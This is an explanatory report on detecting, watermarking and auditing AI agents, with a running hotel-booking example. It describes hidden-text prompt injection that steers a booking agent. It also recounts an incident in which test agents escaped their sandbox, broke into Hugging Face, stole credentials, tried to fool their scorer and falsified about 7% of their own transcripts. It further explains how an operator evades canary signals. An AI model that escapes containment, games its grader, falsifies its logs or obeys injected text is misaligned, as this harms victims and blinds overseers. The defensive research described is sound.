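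Speakers at a 2026 conference compared agents with service accounts, the accounts that conventional automated programs use, according to Corbado, a login technology company. A program with a service account runs only the steps its developers wrote. The main threat is a stolen credential, and the remedy is to replace it. An agent also reads and acts on text from strangers, so an attacker can influence it through that text without stealing anything. The speakers pointed out that in such a case the agent's key was authorized, but nothing governed what the agent did with it.

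Replacing the start-up's key would not help here, because the next agent to read the page would sign its holds with the new key. In the Nikon case, the camera also used a genuine key to sign something it should have rejected. But Nikon can try to fix one faulty camera mode, whereas a booking agent has to read strangers' web pages to do its job.

Limits that the agent can't change are more useful. If the traveller's token allows two rooms and the hotel's software enforces the limit, the third hold fails no matter what the agent has read. But an attacker can work within the limit by using the hidden text to steer the agent to a single overpriced room at the competitor's hotel. That booking would have a valid signature and stay within the traveller's permission.

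Hijacking also gives a dishonest operator another excuse. If the hotel's log contains a valid signature, the start-up can't plausibly claim that somebody merely copied its name, but it can claim that somebody planted an instruction for its agent. The hotel can't check this from the requests, and any surviving evidence is in the start-up's own record of what the agent read.

### Judging what a visitor wants

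A request can be harmful even when its sender is correctly identified, so some security specialists want services to consider intent too. Akamai (2025), which sells bot management, advises websites to understand each bot's "intent and identity" before they allow, delay or deny it. Reyzelman takes a similar view of the new identity systems for agents.

Sometimes a request reveals the visitor's intent. A crawler that collects web pages has no reason to request a file of passwords, so a website can refuse such requests from anyone, even a visitor with a valid signature. GreyNoise also finds it suspicious when a supposed crawler never opens robots.txt. But it advises websites to judge this over several days, because real crawlers keep a copy of the file and don't fetch it on every visit.

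The owner learns much less from a request to hold a room. It could come from a traveller who will certainly arrive, an agent that is still comparing prices, or an agent that has read the competitor's page. By the fortieth hold the owner can see a pattern, but 40 fans booking rooms for the same concert might produce a similar one. It also isn't clear whose intent the owner should look for, since the traveller wanted a cheap bed, the start-up wanted a satisfied customer, and the competitor wanted the hotel to appear full.

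A signed statement of purpose wouldn't help, since a hijacked agent could sign a false one. The hotel could instead watch an unfamiliar agent before deciding how to treat it. Akamai reports that its customers monitor bots more than 90% of the time before they enforce harsher controls. Monitoring first is reasonable for a bot that reads pages, but an agent can book every room in a small hotel in less than a minute.

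If the hotel required a deposit on each hold, it would not have to guess anyone's intent. But the deposits would not deter the competitor, because the hijacked agent would pay them with the traveller's card.

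## Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

If an agent doesn't sign its requests or give a name, the hotel has to judge from other evidence whether the visitor is software. People who check pictures face the same problem when a file has no Content Credential or watermark.

### How media detectors work

Most detectors of AI-made media are AI models themselves. Developers train a model on many pictures labelled real or generated until it can tell them apart. It learns small statistical differences that people rarely notice, such as the characteristic grain left by a camera's sensor or the faint repeating pattern left by some image generators. The detector gives each new picture a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which a picture counts as fake.

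The detector can only learn the traces that appear in its training pictures. A new generator may leave different ones, so the detector can miss its pictures until the developers collect examples and retrain it. Editing can also cause errors. When a platform shrinks or compresses a picture, it discards much of the fine detail that contained the traces and adds patterns of its own. The detector may then miss a fake or flag a real photo. Because most social media platforms process pictures this way, a detector's high accuracy on untouched files is a poor guide to its accuracy on pictures in circulation.

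A company should find it much easier to recognise its own output, because it can generate as many training examples as it likes and hide a watermark in every picture. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, tested the public detectors they had found, which came from six of thirteen companies. They reported that, across 243 tests, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. Someone with a picture of unknown origin would have to try all six, and six negative results would not rule out the many generators that have no detector.

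### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model can often choose among several equally good words, and software can hide a watermark in those choices. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers notice nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

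Suppose a text has T tokens, g of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 has z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

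Short texts are much harder to judge. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 65%, but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. The mark is also weak where only one word fits, because the software has no other word to favor.

### Marking an agent's choices

A watermark in an agent's text usually doesn't carry over to its actions. The model may write a sentence about bookmarking a travel post, but the website receives only the command to bookmark it. *Agent Guide* therefore puts the mark in the choice of action. At each step, the agent lists its possible actions and gives each a probability. The software uses a secret key to select favoured actions, raises their probabilities, and draws one action at random using the new probabilities. A checker with the key later counts how many favoured actions the agent took and calculates z as before.

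Huang and colleagues tested this in a simulated social network where agents could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. They gave the agents six personalities and ran each one twice with the mark and twice without, for 50 rounds per run. Marked agents scored between 3.96 and 4.81 and unmarked agents never scored above 1.41, so a threshold of 2 separated them. But twelve unmarked runs are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. Based on these scores, marked agents chose favoured actions 39 to 42 times out of 50. The minimum setting, a 50% boost, would raise an even chance only to 60%, or 30 times out of 50, so the experiment probably steered the agents much harder than that.

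Steering an agent's choices to embed an identifier might not matter when the agent is choosing between liking and sharing a post, but it could spoil a long task in which each step depends on the last. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identifier in the agent's choices without changing how likely each choice is.

Suppose the booking agent gives a 50% chance to comparing prices, 30% to reading reviews and 20% to holding a room. AgentMark splits these probabilities into groups whose members are equally likely:

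| Group | Chance of using the group | Chance of each action within it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 20% | 100% |
| Compare prices, read reviews | 20% | 50% |
| Compare prices, read reviews, hold a room | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance of comparing prices is still 20% + 10% + 20% = 50%, and the chances of the other two actions are also unchanged. The software uses the secret key to select a group, and the next part of the identifier determines which action it takes from that group. A checker who has the key and the original probabilities can work out the group and read that part of the identifier from the action. The group with only one action can't carry any information.

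In a set of simulated household tasks, unmarked agents succeeded 89.5% of the time and agents with AgentMark 89.3%. Agents with a mark that favoured some actions succeeded 78.8% of the time and took about six more steps per task. AgentMark's advantage over that mark was much smaller in tasks that involved choosing and using software tools, where unmarked agents succeeded 59.9% of the time, agents with AgentMark 59.7% and agents with the other mark 58.5%.

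An agent may need many steps to reveal a useful identifier. The household tasks carried about 25 bits each, but the tool tasks carried only about five, enough to distinguish 32 agents. AgentMark can combine several tasks, and it spreads the identifier over many steps so that a checker can recover it from an incomplete log. But the surviving records have to be accurate. After the agent's observations were reworded without changing their meaning, the checker recovered the same bits from only about 17% of the marked steps.

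This works only if the operator cooperates by running the marking software, getting the agent to state its probabilities, keeping the logs and sharing the secret key with the checker. The hotel sees a request to hold a room but not the alternatives the agent considered, so it can't read the mark by itself. An operator willing to do all this for the hotel could more easily sign its requests. The mark may be more useful to operators, for example to recognise a stolen copy of their agent, provided the thief hasn't removed the marking software.

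### What a website can observe

A website can collect several kinds of evidence without the operator's help. The visitor's network address may belong to a data centre. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Scripts on the page can read traits such as the screen size and the number of processor cores, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

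Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built websites for agents to visit and collected 1,383 visits in January and February 2026. The visitors were six AI agents, some older automation tools and the researchers themselves. They then trained classifiers to name the tool behind each visit, or to recognise it as human:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
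|---|---|
| Encryption methods offered | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Both of the above | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
| All combined | 99.3% |

Some agents were easy to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool had. Agents on the researchers' own computers were harder to recognise because they had the same network address as an ordinary browser and often the same encryption list. Some of these agents ran on the two Linux laptops that the researchers used for the human visits, so the classifiers had to do more than recognise the machine. But all the human visits came from those two laptops, so the study does not show how often the classifiers would mistake other people for agents.

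Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) used a broader human sample in *FP-Agent*. They asked 56 students and seven AI agents to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents behaved very differently from the students. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, while others averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each button, and their pages scrolled in sudden steps.

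F1 measures a classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of each group and makes few false identifications. The classifier's F1 score was about 0.82 from browser traits, more than 0.99 from behaviour and 1 from both. On a task it had not seen in training, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding browser traits raised it above 0.93. Some of the errors confused one agent with another, which would matter less to a hotel that only wanted to know whether a visitor was software.

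Existing defences made little use of this evidence. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs. Paid services may do better, and the agents in both studies may have changed since they were tested.

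### Trouble with unfamiliar agents

Agent detectors, like detectors of AI-made pictures, perform worse on new products. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate humans from conventional bots, then tested them on sessions by an agent running on Claude. Three of the classifiers each labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth detected them all. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third category, the detectors they tested recognised every agent session.

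The program that controlled the browser produced few mouse movements and unnaturally uniform clicks, and the detectors could identify agents from these traces. They did not need the pauses for thought between bursts of activity that the researchers had expected to reveal agents. The perfect score is therefore evidence about one common way of controlling a browser, and an agent built on different software may not leave the same traces.

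In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they tried to identify the model behind an agent. They had 14 models carry out research and shopping tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon and recorded the timing and type of each action. Their classifier recognised individual models with F1 scores of up to 0.96. But when they changed the software that turned the model's decisions into clicks, performance fell almost to chance. Training on both versions of the software raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81.

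They also left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models, but below 0.5 for one model on three of the four sets of tasks. A website could collect examples of each new model and retrain, as developers of media detectors do, but it would always lag behind new releases. Lugoloobi and colleagues also point out that a malicious website could use the same technique to choose an attack that suits the model.

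### Decoys for attacking agents

Defenders know even less about agents that break into computer systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that knowledge of these agents' signatures and behaviour is "almost entirely lacking". They expect attacking agents to vary their methods more than conventional attackers do, so any signature defenders find may soon be out of date.

An agent honeypot is a decoy system designed to attract autonomous attackers. Ordinary users have no reason to enter a decoy, so almost any activity there is worth investigating. Defenders can also record how the attacker works. Among other proposals, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents, and that governments and philanthropists pay for public research into better designs.

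The hotel could try something similar by adding a fake room to the code of its web page without displaying it. An attempt to book that room would suggest that software was reading the code. But screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may also read hidden text, so a badly designed decoy could flag a blind guest as an agent.

### Why a good detector flags so many people

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a booking site gets a million sessions in a month, 2% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

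- Of the 20,000 agent sessions, it flags 19,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 980,000 human sessions, it flags 9,800.

The detector flags 28,800 sessions in total, and 9,800 of them, or 34%, are human. The result depends heavily on how common agents are and on the false-alarm rate:

| Agents' share of sessions | False alarms among humans | Human share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 84% |
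| 2% | 1% | 34% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

As agents become more common, a smaller share of flagged sessions will be human, even if the detector doesn't improve. For now, a site with few agents needs a very low false-alarm rate, and small studies can't show that a detector has one. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, or about 109 of their 546 human sessions, and their best classifier made no mistakes on those. But a detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of humans would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 109 sessions. At that rate, 58% of the flagged sessions in the example would be human.

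### Who pays for the mistakes

A detector that misses an agent can harm the hotel, but one that mistakes a person for an agent can also harm the visitor, who may have to solve a puzzle or may not get a room at all. The hotel may lose a guest without knowing it. If a proxy company runs the detector, the company decides how suspicious a session must look before the software acts, but it doesn't lose the booking. A journalist who gets a high score from a picture detector can look for other evidence before publishing, whereas a website usually acts on the score at once, and the visitor may never learn why the page failed to load.

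False alarms also affect some people more than others. Someone who navigates a website by keyboard may produce no mouse movement. Dictation software and password managers can insert a whole line of text at once. People with motor impairments may use devices that produce very regular clicks. These are among the signs that detectors use to recognise agents. The human data in the study by Choudhary and colleagues came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, and the participants in *FP-Agent* were all undergraduates, so neither study is a good guide to how often a detector would flag users of assistive software.

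A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate among people who use assistive software. Suppose they account for 1% of the human sessions in the example, or 9,800, and the detector flags half of those. That is 4,900 false alarms, half of the total. The site could report a false-alarm rate of 1% while a disabled customer had to prove they were human on about half of their visits. They would usually have to solve a CAPTCHA, which may itself be difficult for them.

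A site can reduce the harm by responding more mildly, for example by asking a flagged visitor to confirm a booking by text message instead of blocking them. It should also measure errors separately for people who use assistive software, and give anyone it blocks a way to contact staff.

### Are agents as hard to detect as synthetic media?

Someone who fakes a picture can make many versions and publish only the most convincing one, but an agent has to get through a whole visit, giving the website more evidence with each click. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that correctly separated six kinds of agent from one another, from people and from older crawlers when it had all the evidence from a visit. After only three requests, its F1 score was just over 0.6.

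A website can also change what it shows a visitor and observe the response. In one test, a quiz had answer buttons whose labels in the page's code didn't match the words on the screen. An agent that reads the code may choose a different button from one that looks at a screenshot. An expert examining a picture can't run this kind of test and can only analyze what is already in the file.

But unlike someone checking a picture, the hotel can't wait for a better detector. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a classifier that used both behaviour and browser traits kept improving for about a minute, and by then an agent could have held every room.

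Agents in the user's own browser are much harder to detect, because they share the user's network address and cookies. Wang and colleagues found that three such agents produced identical browser traits on the same type of Mac, because the traits came from the computer and its browser. Detection therefore has to rely on behaviour, but much of the difference between agent and human behaviour comes from how current software operates a browser. A company could remove that difference unintentionally in a routine update that made its agent work on more websites. A traveller might also choose a room personally and let the agent fill in the form, so neither "human" nor "agent" would be correct.

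In such cases, detection could become even harder than it is for pictures. A picture has millions of pixels in which a generator may leave traces, but a request to hold a hotel room can be a few dozen characters long. If the agent sends exactly what the traveller would have sent, nothing in the request reveals the agent. For now, an agent running in the cloud is probably easier to detect than a good synthetic picture, at least if the detector's developers have seen that agent before. This may not last, and it may not apply to an agent on a guest's laptop.

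### Limiting the action

A service can avoid much of the problem by limiting what any visitor can do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior leaders in business and public services, recommends preparing both for agents that identify themselves and for agents that look just like the customer. If an agent offers a signature and permission, the service should check them. Before any important action, it should also have safeguards in place that work without them: a spending cap, a fresh request for the person's consent, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

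The hotel could apply these ideas to every visitor:

- **Cap:** Each phone number can hold two rooms.
- **Confirmation:** The hotel sends a text message before the second hold, and the guest has to reply.
- **Receipt:** The guest gets a list of current holds, with a link to cancel each one.
- **Reversal:** A hold expires after two hours unless the guest confirms it.

If the traveller's agent misunderstood its instructions, it would get one room, and the traveller would have to confirm the second hold before it took effect. The rules would also work against a conventional script or a careless person with many browser tabs open. Guests who use assistive software would face the same rules, but the hotel would need to offer another way to confirm to anyone who couldn't use text messages.

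Each limit can fail. A cap on holds per phone number works only if getting another number costs more than a hold is worth. A confirmation request has to reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control, or the agent could answer it itself. People who get too many requests will start approving them without reading. Reversing a hold helps only while the hotel still has time to sell the room.

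Limits also add work for honest customers, so a service should save the stricter ones for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. For example, a non-refundable booking for ten rooms probably needs confirmation, but reading a price list doesn't. Loosemore notes that early payment schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record, but doesn't yet know whether this will work for benefits, health, housing and complaints.

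Limiting the number of requests each person can make also cannot control the total. According to Loosemore, objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. A cap of one objection per household would not have helped much, because each household was entitled to object.

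## Audit trails and tracing an action to an account

Caps and confirmations limit the damage an agent can do, but some bad bookings will still get through. To find out what went wrong, the hotel and the start-up need an audit trail, meaning records that let someone reconstruct what an agent did, when, and on whose authority. The hotel's server log recorded 40 requests and the addresses they came from, but not why the agent sent them.

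### What to record

A useful trail follows the booking from the traveller's instruction to the held room:

| Part | In the hotel case | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Find a cheap room for Saturday night" | Start-up, perhaps the traveller |
| Authority | A token for up to two rooms until 18:00 | Start-up, and the hotel if it saved a copy |
| Model call | The text sent to the model, and its reply | Start-up and AI company |
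| Tool call | The command that sent the request to the hotel | Start-up |
| Outside effect | A double room held for 24 hours | Hotel |
| Time | When each step happened | Every party, by its own clock |

The model calls and tool calls need separate records because they can reveal different faults. If the start-up finds one model reply asking for a room, followed by 40 tool calls, its software probably repeated the request by mistake. If it finds 40 model replies, each asking for a room, it should check whether the model had read the competitor's hidden instruction before the first one. If it hadn't, the model may have misjudged the task, or the traveller may have asked for 40 rooms.

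Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each party keep its own records and label them with a shared trace identifier. In a format like theirs, the start-up's record of one hold might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trip-81",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:00:01Z",
  "type": "action",
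  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "run-7730"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "traveller-58c1"},
  "action": {"target": "hotel.example", "operation": "hold_room"},
  "authorization": {"scope": ["hold-room"],
                    "expires_at": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"}
}
```

Every record of the traveller's errand has the same `trace_id`, including the hotel's record of the hold. The `parent_id` points to the record of the instruction that led to this action. Other types of record cover prompts and approvals, grants of authority from one agent to another, and changes in permission. For example, if the traveller approved a third room at noon, an auditor could see that the agent didn't have permission for it at 10:00.

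### How a hash chain reveals tampering

The start-up holds most of the audit trail and has the strongest reason to alter it. If the hotel demands compensation, a start-up employee could change "hold 40 rooms" to "hold one room" in a log file within seconds.

A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

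h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If somebody edits entry 1, h₁ changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hashes no longer match.

However, the start-up could recalculate the later hashes too, so the chain protects the log only if somebody outside the company has a copy of an earlier hash. If the start-up sends its latest hash to an independent service at 11:00, it can't change anything from before 11:00 without contradicting the service's copy. It can still rewrite or delete later entries, so it needs to send hashes often if it wants others to trust its log.

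Kühlewind and Birkholz would use a transparency log for this. An outside operator adds signed records to a list that can only grow and issues a receipt for each one. The start-up could register a hash of the traveller's conversation and keep the text private, but the entry would still show that an interaction took place at that time.

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the start-up's software recorded one hold instead of 40, its log would still be consistent. The hotel's records would contradict it, so each party has good reason to keep its own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want services to record requests as they arrive, without relying on the agent's report of what it did. They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

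### Why an agent's history doesn't travel

A Content Credential also links its records with hashes, but those records travel inside the file. As long as the metadata survives, anyone who downloads the hotel's edited photo gets its signed history without contacting the camera maker.

A held room is a row in the hotel's database. The trace identifier can show which records belong to the same task, but an auditor still has to get those records from each party, and one deleted log leaves a gap.

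Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option closer to a Content Credential, in which agents send their records to the agents they deal with over the same connection. If the hotel used an agent to take bookings, it could receive the start-up's account of the hold on Friday, before anyone had a reason to change it. But each company would store its own agent's records, so an auditor would have to trust those companies more than it would have to trust an independent store.

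Separate records are harder to erase. Stripping a photo's metadata removes the whole history from that copy, but nobody in the hotel case can delete everyone's logs. Separate records also avoid sending every hotel the full conversation with the agent, which the traveller probably doesn't want. A shared trace identifier carries the same privacy risk as a shared agent identifier, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest per-service identifiers where nobody needs to match the records.

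### The IETF's response

In May 2026, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session to set up a working group on these problems. Their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), points out that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but companies have no common way to connect the parts.

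The architecture draft gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the customer can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Some participants doubted that the subject needed its own group. In the IETF mailing-list discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with groups that already work on OAuth and software identity. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to Kühlewind's document history. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September, but it is their own proposal, with no formal standing. The subject came up again at IETF 127, in the session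 on tracing agents' actions.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Five days after the IETF declined the request, AI agents began breaking into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents had escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. At the time, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

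An intruder ran unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. By 16 July, when the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. But it did not know whose agents they were, which model they used, or even whether a vendor hosted the model or it was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it.

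Hugging Face had better evidence of the attack than victims usually do. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from a third party's system that the agents had used as a base, and then matched them with its platform logs. A victim with only its own logs would have known much less.

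According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the company's research network on 27 June, before the intrusion began. Staff linked the scan to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to another investigation, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face.

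On 20 July, the companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its evidence. OpenAI thus discovered its role by asking about the credentials (Willison, 2026), and it announced its responsibility the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

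A week had passed since the end of the attack. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but it had no standard way to ask AI companies whether one of their models was involved. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. If Hugging Face had been able to reach the right people at OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI might have shut down the tests before this happened.

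### What METR reconstructed from OpenAI's records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident from the vendor's side in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

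These records changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the exercises, but the agents' messages and reasoning indicated that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A victim's log can show which files an intruder opened, but often not the reason.

OpenAI's records also had gaps. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and none gave the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated those times, then checked their method against exact times that OpenAI recovered for 20 actions.

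More worryingly, about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But a hash chain would not have exposed them, because it would have preserved whatever the transcript recorded. To catch this kind of deception, a company needs a separate record of the command that actually ran, kept where the agent can't change it.

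A hash chain could have shown whether anyone had altered the older messages on the message board, if the hashes had been stored elsewhere during the attack. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful edits or deletions, but they couldn't rule them out.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, and even a complete audit trail is of limited use if nobody can read it reliably. The three delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could check only part of its work. It made several mistakes that they took some time to notice, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart.

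### When the vendor notices first

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on accounts that were using Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced the activity to an espionage campaign and banned the accounts. The attackers were a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that aimed at roughly thirty targets, according to Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*

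Anthropic started with the accounts and could use the logged sessions to work out whom the group had attacked, while Hugging Face started with the damage and had to find out who was responsible. An AI company is better placed to identify an account, but it first has to notice that something is wrong. Commands for breaking into a server look suspicious in a log, but a request to hold a hotel room looks like ordinary travel planning, so the AI company would probably never notice the 40 holds unless the hotel complained.

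### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

Even with a complaint, the vendor needs a way to find the right session. The hotel can see the holds but not the model calls, while the vendor can see the model calls but not the holds. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the two with a canary, which is distinctive content that somebody plants where the agent will read it. At the hotel, their protocol could work like this:

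1. The hotel reports the problem to an authorised party, such as the police or the abuse team at its proxy company. Vendors accept search requests only from authorised parties.
2. The authorised party adds an unusual code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, to the page that confirms the agent's next hold.
3. The agent reads the page, and the start-up's software sends the text to the model to decide what to do next. The AI company's log now contains the code, along with the start-up's account.
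4. The authorised party notes that the agent read the page at 10:00:02. It sends the code to the participating vendors and asks them to search a short period around that time.
5. The AI company finds the code in one session and identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the start-up, or give the authorised party the details through a legal process.

The agent doesn't need an identifier, and the start-up doesn't have to cooperate or know about the search. The AI company runs the search itself, so the authorised party doesn't see other customers' sessions.

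The hotel may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues say any sufficiently long text will work if it is unique within the period searched. If the hotel gives each hold a long random reference number, the agent has probably already sent 40 usable codes to the model. The search could then begin after the event, provided the AI company still has its logs.

The protocol identifies only the account that made the model calls, which here belongs to the start-up. The hotel would still need the start-up's records to find out which traveller gave the instruction and what it was.

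Planting a code is harder if nobody can contact the agent. The authorised party has to predict where the agent will go next, for example by noticing that it is working through a company's servers in order. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the code, and the search finds nothing but doesn't implicate anyone else.

### Signals for an operator who wants to hide

An exact code can disappear by accident, for instance if speech recognition software transcribes it incorrectly. An operator who expects a search can also remove it on purpose. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues plant properties in the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. The agent needs much of this information for its task, so removing it makes the agent less useful.

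One such property can't identify a session because many sessions share it. Many callers are angry, for example. The authorised party therefore plants a secret combination of properties. In the experiment with conversations, the researchers used combinations of five writing patterns from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 possible combinations. The vendor's software then counts how many of the five appear in each session and reports a match if it finds at least three.

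The combination is much rarer than its parts. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each pattern appears in 12% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The chance that a conversation contains at least three of the chosen five is

10(0.12)³(0.88)² + 5(0.12)⁴(0.88) + (0.12)⁵ ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they used a small language model to generate 200,000 exchanges about everyday subjects, then rewrote some of the human turns to include the chosen patterns. For web pages, they added properties to real pages from a public archive, as if a scraping agent were collecting them. For cyberattacks, they ran an agent on 15 hacking exercises they had built and put the properties in the pages it had to read.

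With five planted properties, they recovered the following shares of marked items:

| Setting | No attempt to evade | Adversary without the list of possible properties | Adversary with the list | False matches among unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

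The adversary with the list defeated most searches for conversations, even without knowing which five properties the researchers had chosen. Searches for web pages were harder to defeat because the pages repeat the same information in headings, menus and text.

Planting more properties can help. In a separate test with nine properties per conversation, the researchers recovered 84.7% even though the adversary had the list, but that test may have allowed more false matches. Evasion also made the attacker less effective. In cyber tests with six planted properties, the agent solved 39% of the exercises when it didn't try to evade and 17% when it did. The planted properties themselves seem to have made the exercises harder, since the agent solved 46% without them.

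The results in the table are probably somewhat optimistic. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the software had more text to find the properties in. The researchers didn't run a comparison with equal lengths. The cyber false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions. Synthetic conversations may also be more uniform than those in a real vendor's logs.

Exact codes were more reliable when the operator wasn't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and in the cyber exercises. Ordinary software lost some codes when it extracted content from web pages, but the eight most durable codes in visible text each survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model did the extraction.

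### What a match is worth

Suppose somebody plants five properties in a conversation with an agent, and 10,000 unrelated sessions are active at the vendor during the period searched. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search returns about 150 unrelated sessions. It will probably return the right one too, but a match chosen at random has less than a 1% chance of being correct. There would be about 360 false matches at the rate for cyber sessions, and about 1,060 at the rate for web pages.

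A large vendor could have a million active sessions, which would mean 15,000 false matches at the 1.5% rate. The authorised party also may not know which vendor to ask, and every vendor that runs the search will return some sessions by chance. If the agent never used a vendor's model, all the sessions that vendor returned would belong to innocent customers.

A match is therefore a reason to open an inquiry, but it can't prove that the account's owner did anything wrong. Chocron and colleagues intend the search to produce a ranked list for people to review, and they warn that vendors should set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm.

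A stricter rule shortens the list but misses more of the right sessions. When the researchers planted nine properties and required at least six to match, the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.2%, or 20 sessions in 10,000, but they recovered only 79% of the marked conversations.

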